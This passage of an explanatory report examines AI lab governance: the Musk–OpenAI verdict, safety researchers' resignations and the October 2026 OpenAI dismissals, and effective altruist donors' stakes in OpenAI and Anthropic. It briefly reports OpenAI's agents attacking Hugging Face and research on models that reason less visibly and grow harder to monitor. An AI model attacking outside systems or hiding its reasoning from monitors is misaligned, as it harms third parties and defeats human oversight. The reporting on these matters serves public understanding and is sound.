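On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors found, after two hours of deliberation, that Musk had missed the legal deadline for his claims. The jury was advisory, so the decision was up to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted the finding and dismissed the claims the same day, the Associated Press reported.

The court therefore did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity. It also made no finding on whether Altman had lied to his directors, and would not have needed to even if Musk had sued in time. OpenAI's win doesn't prove that Toner and McCauley were wrong. It also doesn't support the view, sometimes held by Musk's supporters, that a technicality hid a strong case. An appeal would have to begin with the deadline, so it would be unlikely to resolve any of these questions soon.

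The expert evidence has the same gap. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that a nonprofit's board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely told people that none was required, even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer assumed that Molo would prove those facts, and the jury never had to decide whether Molo had done so.

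## What safety staff have said in their own names

Safety staff who write a resignation post or an open letter choose what to cover, and nobody cross-examines them, whereas the witnesses at the Musk trial had to answer questions from lawyers who held their old messages. But safety staff put their names to claims about events they took part in, often at some personal sacrifice, and their employers usually reply.

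### Advice without a veto

Safety staff test models before release, do research on how to control them, and advise the people who decide what to release. Korbak, Wang and Balesni had jobs at OpenAI that covered all of this, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the open letter they wrote after the company dismissed them in October 2026. Balesni tested whether models pursued aims their developers hadn't intended. Wang co-led the programme of safety cases, which are written arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Korbak helped write the company's safety strategy and investigated why its newest models had become harder to monitor.

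None of these jobs includes the power to stop a release. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety rules, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can overrule the leadership, but its members are directors, not researchers. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous can write a memo, persuade a manager, appeal to the committee or resign.

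*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October 2026 letter from twenty House Democrats about a warning from two OpenAI employees. According to the letter, the employees told executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that they needed quick testing to meet their release dates. The lawmakers took this from The New York Times, so it is at least third-hand, and the executives may have had other reasons that the letter leaves out. If the account is right, the employees' advice failed, and they had no means of acting on the problem they had found.

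### Jan Leike and the 20% pledge

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, under Sutskever and Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years, which was in effect a research budget, since AI researchers can't do much without computing power.

Both leaders announced their resignations on a Tuesday in May 2024. That Friday Leike explained his decision on X, in posts that Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", that he had for some time disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that his team had been struggling for computing power. The same day, OpenAI said it was closing the team and "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts".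 An unnamed source told CNBC that some members were moving to several other teams, according to Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*, a Romanian summary of CNBC's report.

Altman agreed with Leike on X that the company had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. He did not say whether the team had received its 20%. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee, which Altman initially helped lead. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, presented this as Altman taking over the work of the team he had just dismantled. That is a little unfair, because the committee's job was to review safeguards, not do research, but this also means that it didn't replace the team.

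People disagree about how much computing power the team received, partly because they describe the promise differently. In its original 2023 announcement, OpenAI offered 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". Transformer wrote of 20% of the company's total, and a letter to Altman published by Senator Schatz's office (2024) asked whether OpenAI would still dedicate 20% of its computing resources to research on AI safety. The amount in the announcement is fixed, so its share of the total shrinks as OpenAI's capacity grows. If capacity increased tenfold, that share would fall to 2%.

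Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team never got its 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. The New Yorker's sources made a similar complaint two years later. Altman answered the senators' question in a post in the summer of 2024, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This could be a larger promise than the original, or a much easier one to keep, because "safety efforts" might include work such as preventing rude chatbot answers.

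OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many processors or hours the team used, figures that would settle most of this. Leike is the best witness because he ran the team and gave his name. But he wrote that the team had *sometimes* struggled for computing power, which doesn't show what percentage it got. The team probably received much less than its leaders had understood the promise to mean. It is less certain whether OpenAI broke the promise as written.

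### Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn"

A month before Leike resigned, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The Information reported the dismissals, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team, and Izmailov had moved from it to work on reasoning.

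Aschenbrenner later gave his own account in a podcast interview, which thezvi summarises in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its models and research secrets from spies, particularly Chinese ones. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with the board. He says that HR gave him an official warning for this and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. By his account, the leak was a harmless brainstorming document that he had shown to three outside researchers for comment.

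OpenAI told The New York Times that raising security concerns had not led to Aschenbrenner's dismissal, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Aschenbrenner admits that he shared a document, which gave the company a rule to cite. He disputes whether anyone would have enforced that rule against an employee who hadn't annoyed management, which would be hard to prove even with the personnel files. Staff later told reporters about years of weak security, and their accounts give his memo some support but don't help explain why OpenAI dismissed him.

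Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who gave up his equity rather than sign OpenAI's exit papers, also left in April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". Nobody could check this prediction at the time because it was about a situation that hadn't arisen.

Transformer counted eight recent departures by people known for their concerns about AI safety. Only three of the ten research contributors to a December 2023 post about Superalignment grants were still at OpenAI. Four of those who left (Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo, Leike and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe) appear not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. This is some evidence that safety staff acted as a group, but Leike had called on the board to resign, so the four didn't agree about the removal.

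In June 2024 Kokotajlo helped organise "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter from eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. They asked the companies to stop using contracts to silence criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous channel to directors and regulators, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels failed. The current OpenAI employees signed anonymously.

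Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories called the company reckless but gave few details. They could answer that confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more, which was the point of their letter, but readers still had to take the recklessness on trust. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and mentioned an anonymous staff hotline. It didn't accept the request to protect staff who went public.

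Joshua Achiam, a researcher who was still at OpenAI, made a better case against the letter than the company did. He accepted that the industry needed some protection for whistleblowers, but thought this proposal would let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right, and that colleagues would then stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. His objection is hard to dismiss, because safety staff have no veto and rely on colleagues for information. But he was also asking them to protect their access by keeping quiet, and if they always do that, the access serves little purpose.

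### Anthropic's pledge and Jacob Coxon

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development of more dangerous models if it couldn't make them safe enough. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's abilities, and it was one of the main reasons outsiders thought Anthropic was more careful than OpenAI. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. Under the new policy, it would consider a delay only if it was both ahead of its competitors and convinced that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

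Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, defended the change in an interview with Time, arguing that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while others went ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who had moved to Anthropic after co-founding Open Philanthropy, also defended the new policy in a post under his own name. The argument is reasonable up to a point, because a pause by the most careful company could leave the least careful one in front. However, Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and the promise would only matter when it was hard to keep.

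The best-known critic to comment on the record was an outsider, Chris Painter, the policy director at METR. He told Time that he could understand the change, but that it was more evidence that society wasn't ready for the risks. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team working on safeguards at Anthropic, had resigned two weeks earlier with a letter about how hard he had found it to let values govern actions there. His letter doesn't mention the pledge, and the close dates and a general remark about values are not enough to show what he thought of a policy that the company hadn't yet announced.

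Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention, and it was mostly a response to events at OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported that METR's account of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face shocked him, and that he resigned days later, warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so he probably meant the warning. Soon afterwards Amodei and Altman both endorsed the idea of slowing the most advanced research, so neither rejected his general warning.

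This makes Coxon a poor example of a dispute inside Anthropic. He may have had complaints about his employer, but his main claim was about the whole industry, and the incident that prompted it happened at a competitor. According to the title of a video linked from CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), an "Anthropic whistleblower", presumably Coxon, later doubled down on the warning in testimony. Testimony adds little to a forecast like this, because questioning a witness can test his memory but doesn't make his predictions more accurate.

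### The dismissals of October 2026

The dispute that ended in three dismissals at OpenAI began with how its models reason. A reasoning model writes out its steps, known as its chain of thought, before it answers. People can read these steps and sometimes catch the model planning something it shouldn't. Researchers call this monitorability, and it depends on the model doing its important thinking in writing. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper, with Wang among the co-authors, arguing that AI companies should preserve monitorability.

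By the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. According to The Wall Street Journal, Balesni posted it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist. Balesni and others then wrote a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed this second proposal with a director and a senior executive, removed the company's secrets, and showed it to Greenblatt after OpenAI authorised him to.

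Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that colleagues disagreed over how much METR should see. Korbak says he worried METR would get too little access. OpenAI says Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety, wanted to make sure outsiders couldn't view its intellectual property. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs, so he was involved in both Balesni's work and Korbak's.

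On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the story "confused". OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see Balesni's Signal messages with him. Greenblatt told the Journal that he had not leaked confidential information to The Information.

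Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October. The Wall Street Journal published its first report the same day. In a passage that thezvi quotes, it cited people familiar with the matter and said OpenAI had parted ways with three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The three researchers say they did not tell the press. If so, someone else supplied the first public account, which presented them as having given away secrets.

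In its first statement, OpenAI said the three researchers, whom it did not name, had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. A week later the researchers published their letter and posted individual accounts on X.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
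|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, through channels OpenAI hadn't approved | Talking to METR was his job | Signal was not approved, but was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety groups | He had clearance and took secrets out first | The same |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |

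Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him its reason for firing him orally, without details of what he had said or when. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints his post, in which he describes a security guard taking his badge and walking him out. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings about the loss of monitorability. He and Balesni also say that OpenAI's leaders mentioned their disappearing messages. Korbak calls these a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Many people there do use them, but that doesn't establish that OpenAI allowed them for this work.

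Wang's case, by contrast, didn't involve outsiders. She had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and says she asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier. According to the letter, the IT department failed to do so, and the executive's messages appeared in her inbox without any sign of whom they were for. When she clicked on a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself, which suggests that it objected to something she did with it. She says she was told she had done this "repeatedly", but she describes one mistake. The company's email logs would probably show which account is closer to the truth.

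The letter is worded more carefully than the posts. The three write that they do not *believe* they ever went beyond their jobs in their outside contacts, and that Korbak "made every effort" to follow the policies as they then stood. They add that OpenAI was working out its policies for the investigation as it went along. OpenAI calls the same policies "clear". Both descriptions could be honest if the company had a written rule about confidential information and the people working with METR had been treating it loosely with their managers' knowledge. An employee could then break the rule while doing what everyone expected of him.

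OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October in a note that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. They wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, which implies that they didn't consider these good-faith mistakes. The company also told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation, although Korbak says his contact with METR was the only reason he heard.

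Before October all three had criticised OpenAI or the industry in public without losing their jobs. Balesni had written that he put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI had tolerated these opinions for months, which counts against the simplest accusation, that it dismissed them for their opinions. It is harder to rule out the narrower accusation that OpenAI punished them for bringing outsiders too close to its secrets, because OpenAI would describe much of the same conduct as a breach of confidentiality.

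Balesni seems to have become less sure of the motive. In his first posts he called the stated reason a pretext. After the Journal published its longer report, he wrote that part of him hoped it had been only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. That explanation deserves more attention, because the company had just been through a break-in, a leak and the arrest of an engineer accused of bugging a conference room, and frightened managers can treat carelessness as betrayal.

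Former colleagues mostly sided with the researchers. Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, called the dismissals a clear effort to undermine the company's commitments. Girish Sastry, another former employee, wrote that OpenAI had a habit of giving vague explanations and waiting for people to forget. Neither claimed to know what the investigators had found, so their statements are opinions about OpenAI's record. Aschenbrenner's case may also explain the company's silence. He says OpenAI told him exactly what he had done wrong, and thezvi points out that the company looked worse once he repeated it in public.

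### What OpenAI has not disclosed

Nobody outside the company knows what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it, or which policy they allegedly broke. OpenAI has not said whether it still thinks any of them was involved in the leak to The Information. The researchers deny involvement and argue they had no motive, because the article damaged their work on an agreement between companies. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

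The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not seem to have answered publicly. It can fairly say that employers rarely publish personnel files, but Balesni has publicly invited the company to write to him with its specific concerns, which would not require publishing anything.

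The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to pull back from METR or to give outside assessors less access. On 16 November OpenAI signed METR as one of its four embedded assessors, so the first fear was wrong. There is more evidence for the second. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed. OpenAI will also choose which employees Apollo's assessors can talk to. But the company might have set the same limits even if it hadn't dismissed the three researchers.

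On the same day, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames "an internal culture" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, and quotes current and former employees on the danger of losing control of AI. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had been open about the incident and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The state's claims are untested, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal warnings and the replies to them, which would be better evidence about its culture than either side's posts on X.

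### Counting signatures

In the summer of 2026, staff at the major AI developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Wang, who coined the term "pacing" in this sense, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed, and guessed that this was about 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. The researchers wrote in their October letter that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

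Wang's guess implies a total workforce of about 13,900 to 17,300. Published headcounts are rough and quickly outdated, but they make this plausible. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. Press reports from late 2025 and early 2026 put Google DeepMind at around 6,000, Meta's superintelligence division at just under 3,000 and Anthropic at about 2,500. The total is about 16,000, and 1,386 signatures would be about 8.7% of that.

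The real share was probably lower, because these figures leave out xAI and the companies were hiring fast between the spring and the summer. If OpenAI alone had already reached 8,000 employees, the total would be 19,500 and the share about 7%. The 394 signatures at OpenAI come to between 5% and 9% of its staff, depending on which of the two headcounts is closer. Counting the many Google employees who work on AI outside DeepMind as frontier lab employees would also lower the overall share considerably.

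Perhaps one employee in fourteen was willing to sign a public call for slower development. The proportion who agreed with it must be higher, since some must have agreed but stayed quiet. Others had never seen the letter, worked in sales and had no opinion, or thought it was a bad idea. Unlike the staff who demanded Altman's return in 2023, the signatories had no share sale to protect by signing, so each signature is probably better evidence of what the person thought.

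The count also shows that the people dismissed were few compared with the hundreds of others OpenAI would have had to remove if it wanted to get rid of everyone who thought AI was moving too fast. The 394 people also far outnumber the eleven from OpenAI behind the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, but this comparison makes the movement look somewhat stronger than it is. The 2024 letter accused the companies of silencing their own staff, while the 2026 letter asked governments to act, which employees can support without criticizing their employer.

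### Who speaks and who stays quiet

Resignation posts are an even worse guide to staff opinion than signatures, because people who leave angry have a reason to write that most contented leavers lack. Suppose that 100 safety researchers leave a company, ten of them alarmed. If half of those ten explain themselves in public and only one in twenty of the others does, readers will see five warnings and four or five friendly farewells, and may well conclude that the staff were evenly divided.

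Fear has the opposite effect, because five warnings would represent 50 alarmed people if only one in ten dared to speak. Both effects were present at OpenAI before the summer of 2024, while its non-disparagement terms discouraged criticism. Nobody can estimate the number of worried employees from the number of posts without knowing how large each effect was, so it makes more sense to judge the posts by their content. Leike's complaint about computing power and Wang's account of the email are specific enough for the company to disprove from its own records if they were false, but Kokotajlo's statement that he lost confidence is not.

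Current employees have said very little about the October dismissals. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. His account is secondhand, and he wants people to think the dismissals did harm. The silence is consistent with what he says, but it would also be expected if lawyers had told everyone to keep quiet, or if most staff thought the decision was fair and didn't want to criticise three popular colleagues who had just lost their jobs. Even the research leaders who defended the decision did so in a note from the company's press account with no individual names.

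Some of the most convincing praise for OpenAI comes from people it dismissed. Korbak and his co-authors write that until that week staff could disagree openly, that the company encouraged them to consult independent experts, and that they were immensely proud to have worked there. They had an interest in making the change look sudden, because that supports their claim that OpenAI changed what dissent it would accept. But former employees with a grievance don't usually praise their employer, and their description fits what Korbak posted while he still worked there.

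Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI, gave it another kind of endorsement when he chose to join the OpenAI Foundation's board. A commenter on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* was "sad and disappointed", and argued that affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter himself, to behave in "low-integrity ways". He has a point, since anyone who wants to keep their influence at a lab has a reason to criticize it less. But almost everyone with first-hand knowledge of a lab has worked for it, advised it or fallen out with it, so a reader who discounted all of them would have almost no first-hand sources left.

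## What financial and board records show about effective altruist donors

Christiano appears in several records connecting effective altruist donors to the labs. In 2017 he worked at OpenAI while advising Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the movement's work on AI. In 2023 Anthropic made him one of the first trustees of the body that now elects most of its directors, and he has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Critics of the movement see careers like this as evidence that a donor network steers the companies. It could also mean that few people worked on AI safety in 2017 and that both companies wanted one of the best known.

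Grant pages, court filings and share registers can settle part of this argument because they show what power a donor had. Once a grant is paid, the donor has little power, except that the recipient may hope for another. Shares give their holder a claim on profits and sometimes a vote, depending on the class of share. Directors vote on who runs the organisation, but they must serve the organisation, not the donor who helped them get the seat. A shared social network gives no formal power, but it affects whom people hire, fund and believe. That influence may matter more than a vote, and it leaves the fewest records.

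### The grant that came with a seat at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, at $10 million a year for three years. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee safety and governance work with one other director. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this larger partnership in response. It expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than from OpenAI's use of the money.

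Open Philanthropy wanted influence and said so publicly. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. This was not a plan to take over the company, but people who defend the grant as ordinary charity understate what Open Philanthropy hoped to get from it.

Critics inside the movement noticed the $30 million grant and the board seat at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, treated the money as the price of the seat. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* remembered instead that Altman had invited Open Philanthropy to join in and would not have minded a refusal. Both accounts could be right, since Altman may have casually offered something that Open Philanthropy valued highly.

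The grant was probably a little over a fifth of the donations OpenAI received as a nonprofit. The company has said it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than thirty times the grant.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed its close ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. A funder would normally want more distance between the person recommending a grant and the people receiving it, but publishing the connections let readers judge for themselves.

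Readers can't do the same for most later grants. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures and took down most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. The lack of a disclosure after that date is therefore not evidence that no relationship existed.

It is much harder to establish what Karnofsky achieved on the board. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, but it doesn't seem to have published an answer. Another commenter in the forum discussion pointed out that a director's influence is hard to demonstrate, because nobody knows what the board would have done without him. Amodei, Christiano and others at OpenAI already cared about alignment research, so the company might have done as much of it anyway.

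### Two votes in November 2023

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Daniela Amodei and her colleagues launched Anthropic. McCauley had joined the board in 2018, and Toner joined in September 2021. OpenAI's board chose its own members, and nothing in the published terms of the grant let Open Philanthropy name another director when Karnofsky left. People often call Toner his successor, which is fair as a description of her outlook and background but not of how she joined the board.

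McCauley and Toner both had connections to effective altruism. McCauley served as a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Toner worked at Open Philanthropy before moving to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which started in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy.

No donor had the formal power to direct a vote when the board removed Altman. Open Philanthropy's grant had run out about three years earlier, and it had no shares, contract or employee on the board. A majority of the six-member board was four votes, so even if a donor had dictated how Toner and McCauley voted, it would still have needed Sutskever and D'Angelo. Sutskever had his own long-standing complaints about Altman and only a vague idea of Toner's link to Open Philanthropy.

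D'Angelo had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and he sat on the board of Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Including D'Angelo, three of the four directors who voted against Altman had some connection to Moskovitz or his money. But such connections are common among wealthy people in Silicon Valley, and this one doesn't make D'Angelo an effective altruist. Altman had also worked with Open Philanthropy when he accepted its grant.

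Informal influence is harder to rule out. Toner's employer depended heavily on one donor, and a researcher in that position might avoid offending that donor without being told to. This would explain her vote only if the donor wanted Altman gone, and press reports of the trial mention no message from a donor about the vote. Toner and McCauley said their main reason was Altman's lack of candour, and an executive with no known stake in effective altruism had supplied much of the evidence of this.

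The share of directors with links to the movement also grew by accident. Early in 2023, Toner and McCauley were two of nine directors. Reid Hoffman, Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd then left for their own reasons, and OpenAI did not replace them. If it had filled those seats promptly, Toner's and McCauley's votes would have carried much less weight.

### Who paid for Anthropic

Donors from the same circle bought shares in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first funding round, of $124 million, which was announced in May 2021. Tallinn co-founded Skype and has spent much of his fortune on preventing human extinction. Moskovitz also took part, as did the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who isn't part of the movement.

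In April 2022 Anthropic announced a second round of $580 million, led by Bankman-Fried. His exchange, FTX, put in about $500 million of it. So most of Anthropic's funding in its first two years came from people who were part of effective altruism or close to it. A group of researchers who had just built GPT-3 could probably have found other investors in 2021, but perhaps not ones so willing to wait for a product.

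The FTX stake caused alarm when the exchange collapsed, because its creditors now controlled a large holding in a frontier lab. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a contributor to *If FTX is liquidated who ends up controlling Anthropic* suggested that the shares might carry no vote, but was guessing because the company's governing documents weren't public. Dario Amodei later said in a podcast interview that he had seen enough warning signs in Bankman-Fried to give him non-voting shares and keep him off the board.

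If Amodei's account is right, the largest effective altruist investment in any AI lab carried no voting rights. By the time he gave it, he had good reason to distance himself from Sam Bankman-Fried, a convicted fraudster, and the account credited his own foresight. But many lawyers have since examined the terms of the share sale, so lying about them would have been risky.

FTX held about 7.8% of Anthropic when bankruptcy judge John Dorsey approved a sale of the stake in early 2024, after the estate had reached a compromise with customers who objected, the American Bankruptcy Institute reported. The institute dates FTX's investment to 2021, several months before Anthropic announced the funding round. The estate first sold most of its shares for $884 million. The biggest buyer was a company tied to the government of Abu Dhabi, which took nearly $500 million worth, according to Blockworks' *FTX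 to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The trading firm Jane Street and funds managed by Fidelity bought smaller amounts.

Haqshanas reported in *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings* that the second sale was of 15 million shares at about $30 each, which brought the total to around $1.3 billion. By then Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor, had been out of Anthropic's affairs for more than a year, and investors with no interest in effective altruism owned his shares.

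Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy held a voting seat on Anthropic's small board until May 2024, when he stepped down to concentrate on his Open Philanthropy job. Critics discuss this seat much less than Toner's, but it is better evidence for their case because Muehlhauser worked for the funder while he was on the board, and Moskovitz, the funder's main donor, was also an Anthropic shareholder.

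Tallinn's experience shows that owning shares in a lab gives an investor limited influence over it. He led Anthropic's first funding round. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, published an open letter asking all labs to pause training of their most powerful systems for six months. Tallinn signed it, but Anthropic didn't pause.

### What Amazon and Google bought

Amazon said in September 2023 that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, more than five times the first two rounds combined. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's stock-market filing. The first two rounds were about 0.5% of that total, even counting money from investors with no connection to effective altruism.

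The later investors got little formal control for their money. Amazon and Google together own 28.4% of Anthropic, but their Class N stock has no vote, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* explained shortly before the shares began trading. The founders hold most of the votes through a special share that carries no right to profits.

| Holder | Stake in Anthropic after the flotation | Voting power |
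|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors |
| Each co-founder personally | About 3.2% of Class A shares | About 1.6% on general matters |
| Amazon | 14.7% | None |
| Google | 13.7% | None |

The founders' personal figures come from Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven founders voted together, they would have about 61% of the votes on general matters. Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, so Dario Amodei can't vote the special share alone.

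Tallinn and Moskovitz don't appear in the table because nobody outside the company seems to know what they still own. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* notes that Anthropic didn't have to name most investors with less than 5%. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, their spokesperson told The New York Times. Moskovitz was also funding groups that campaign for AI rules, so the move removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Some conflict remains because a higher share price would still give the nonprofit more to spend.

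Amazon and Google also have leverage that no donor ever had, whether or not they can vote, because Anthropic depends on them for the computing power to run its product. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, at the close of its third funding round, and gave it a new class of stock with power over the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, whose job is to balance the public's interests with those of shareholders. Unlike most trusts, which benefit particular people, the trust is a "purpose trust" whose trustees must pursue the same public purpose as the company, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees also receive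 advance notice of certain major decisions.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a search that lasted about a year. All of them had some link to effective altruism or its donors:

- Zachary Robinson ran the American arm of Effective Ventures and later the Centre for Effective Altruism.
- Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy.
- Neil Buddy Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, had been a managing director at GiveWell, a charity evaluator at the centre of the movement.
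- Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a health charity that GiveWell recommended.
- Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, which took Open Philanthropy's money for research on AI.

This list of trustees is striking because the company could have chosen anyone. The links to effective altruism vary widely in strength, since taking a grant is weaker evidence of belief than running the movement's main organisation. But a board that wanted trustees from several traditions would not have chosen these five.

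CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reported that Matheny and Christiano had left the trust by 2024 and that Bahl and Robinson finished their terms in January 2026. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. They picked Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and, in October 2026, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. With Shah, who chairs it, the trust then had four trustees and one empty seat, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*.

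Shah is the only one of the four with a long record in the movement. Fontaine's think tank has also taken Open Philanthropy grants, but if that made him a member, a large part of Washington's AI policy world would belong too, and membership would not help much in predicting what a person will do.

The seat is empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, stepped down within months of joining to take a job at Anthropic. There is no sign that he was lenient with the company in the hope of a job. But the trustees' independence depends on their having nothing to gain from Anthropic, which isn't true of a trustee who may later work there.

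The directors the trust has chosen are mostly business executives. Its appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. Its other appointees were the software executive Jay Kreps, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft who had worked in Trump's first White House. If effective altruists designed the trust to put their own people in charge, it has largely failed to do so. Mowshowitz, who wants the trust to be tougher, calls it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

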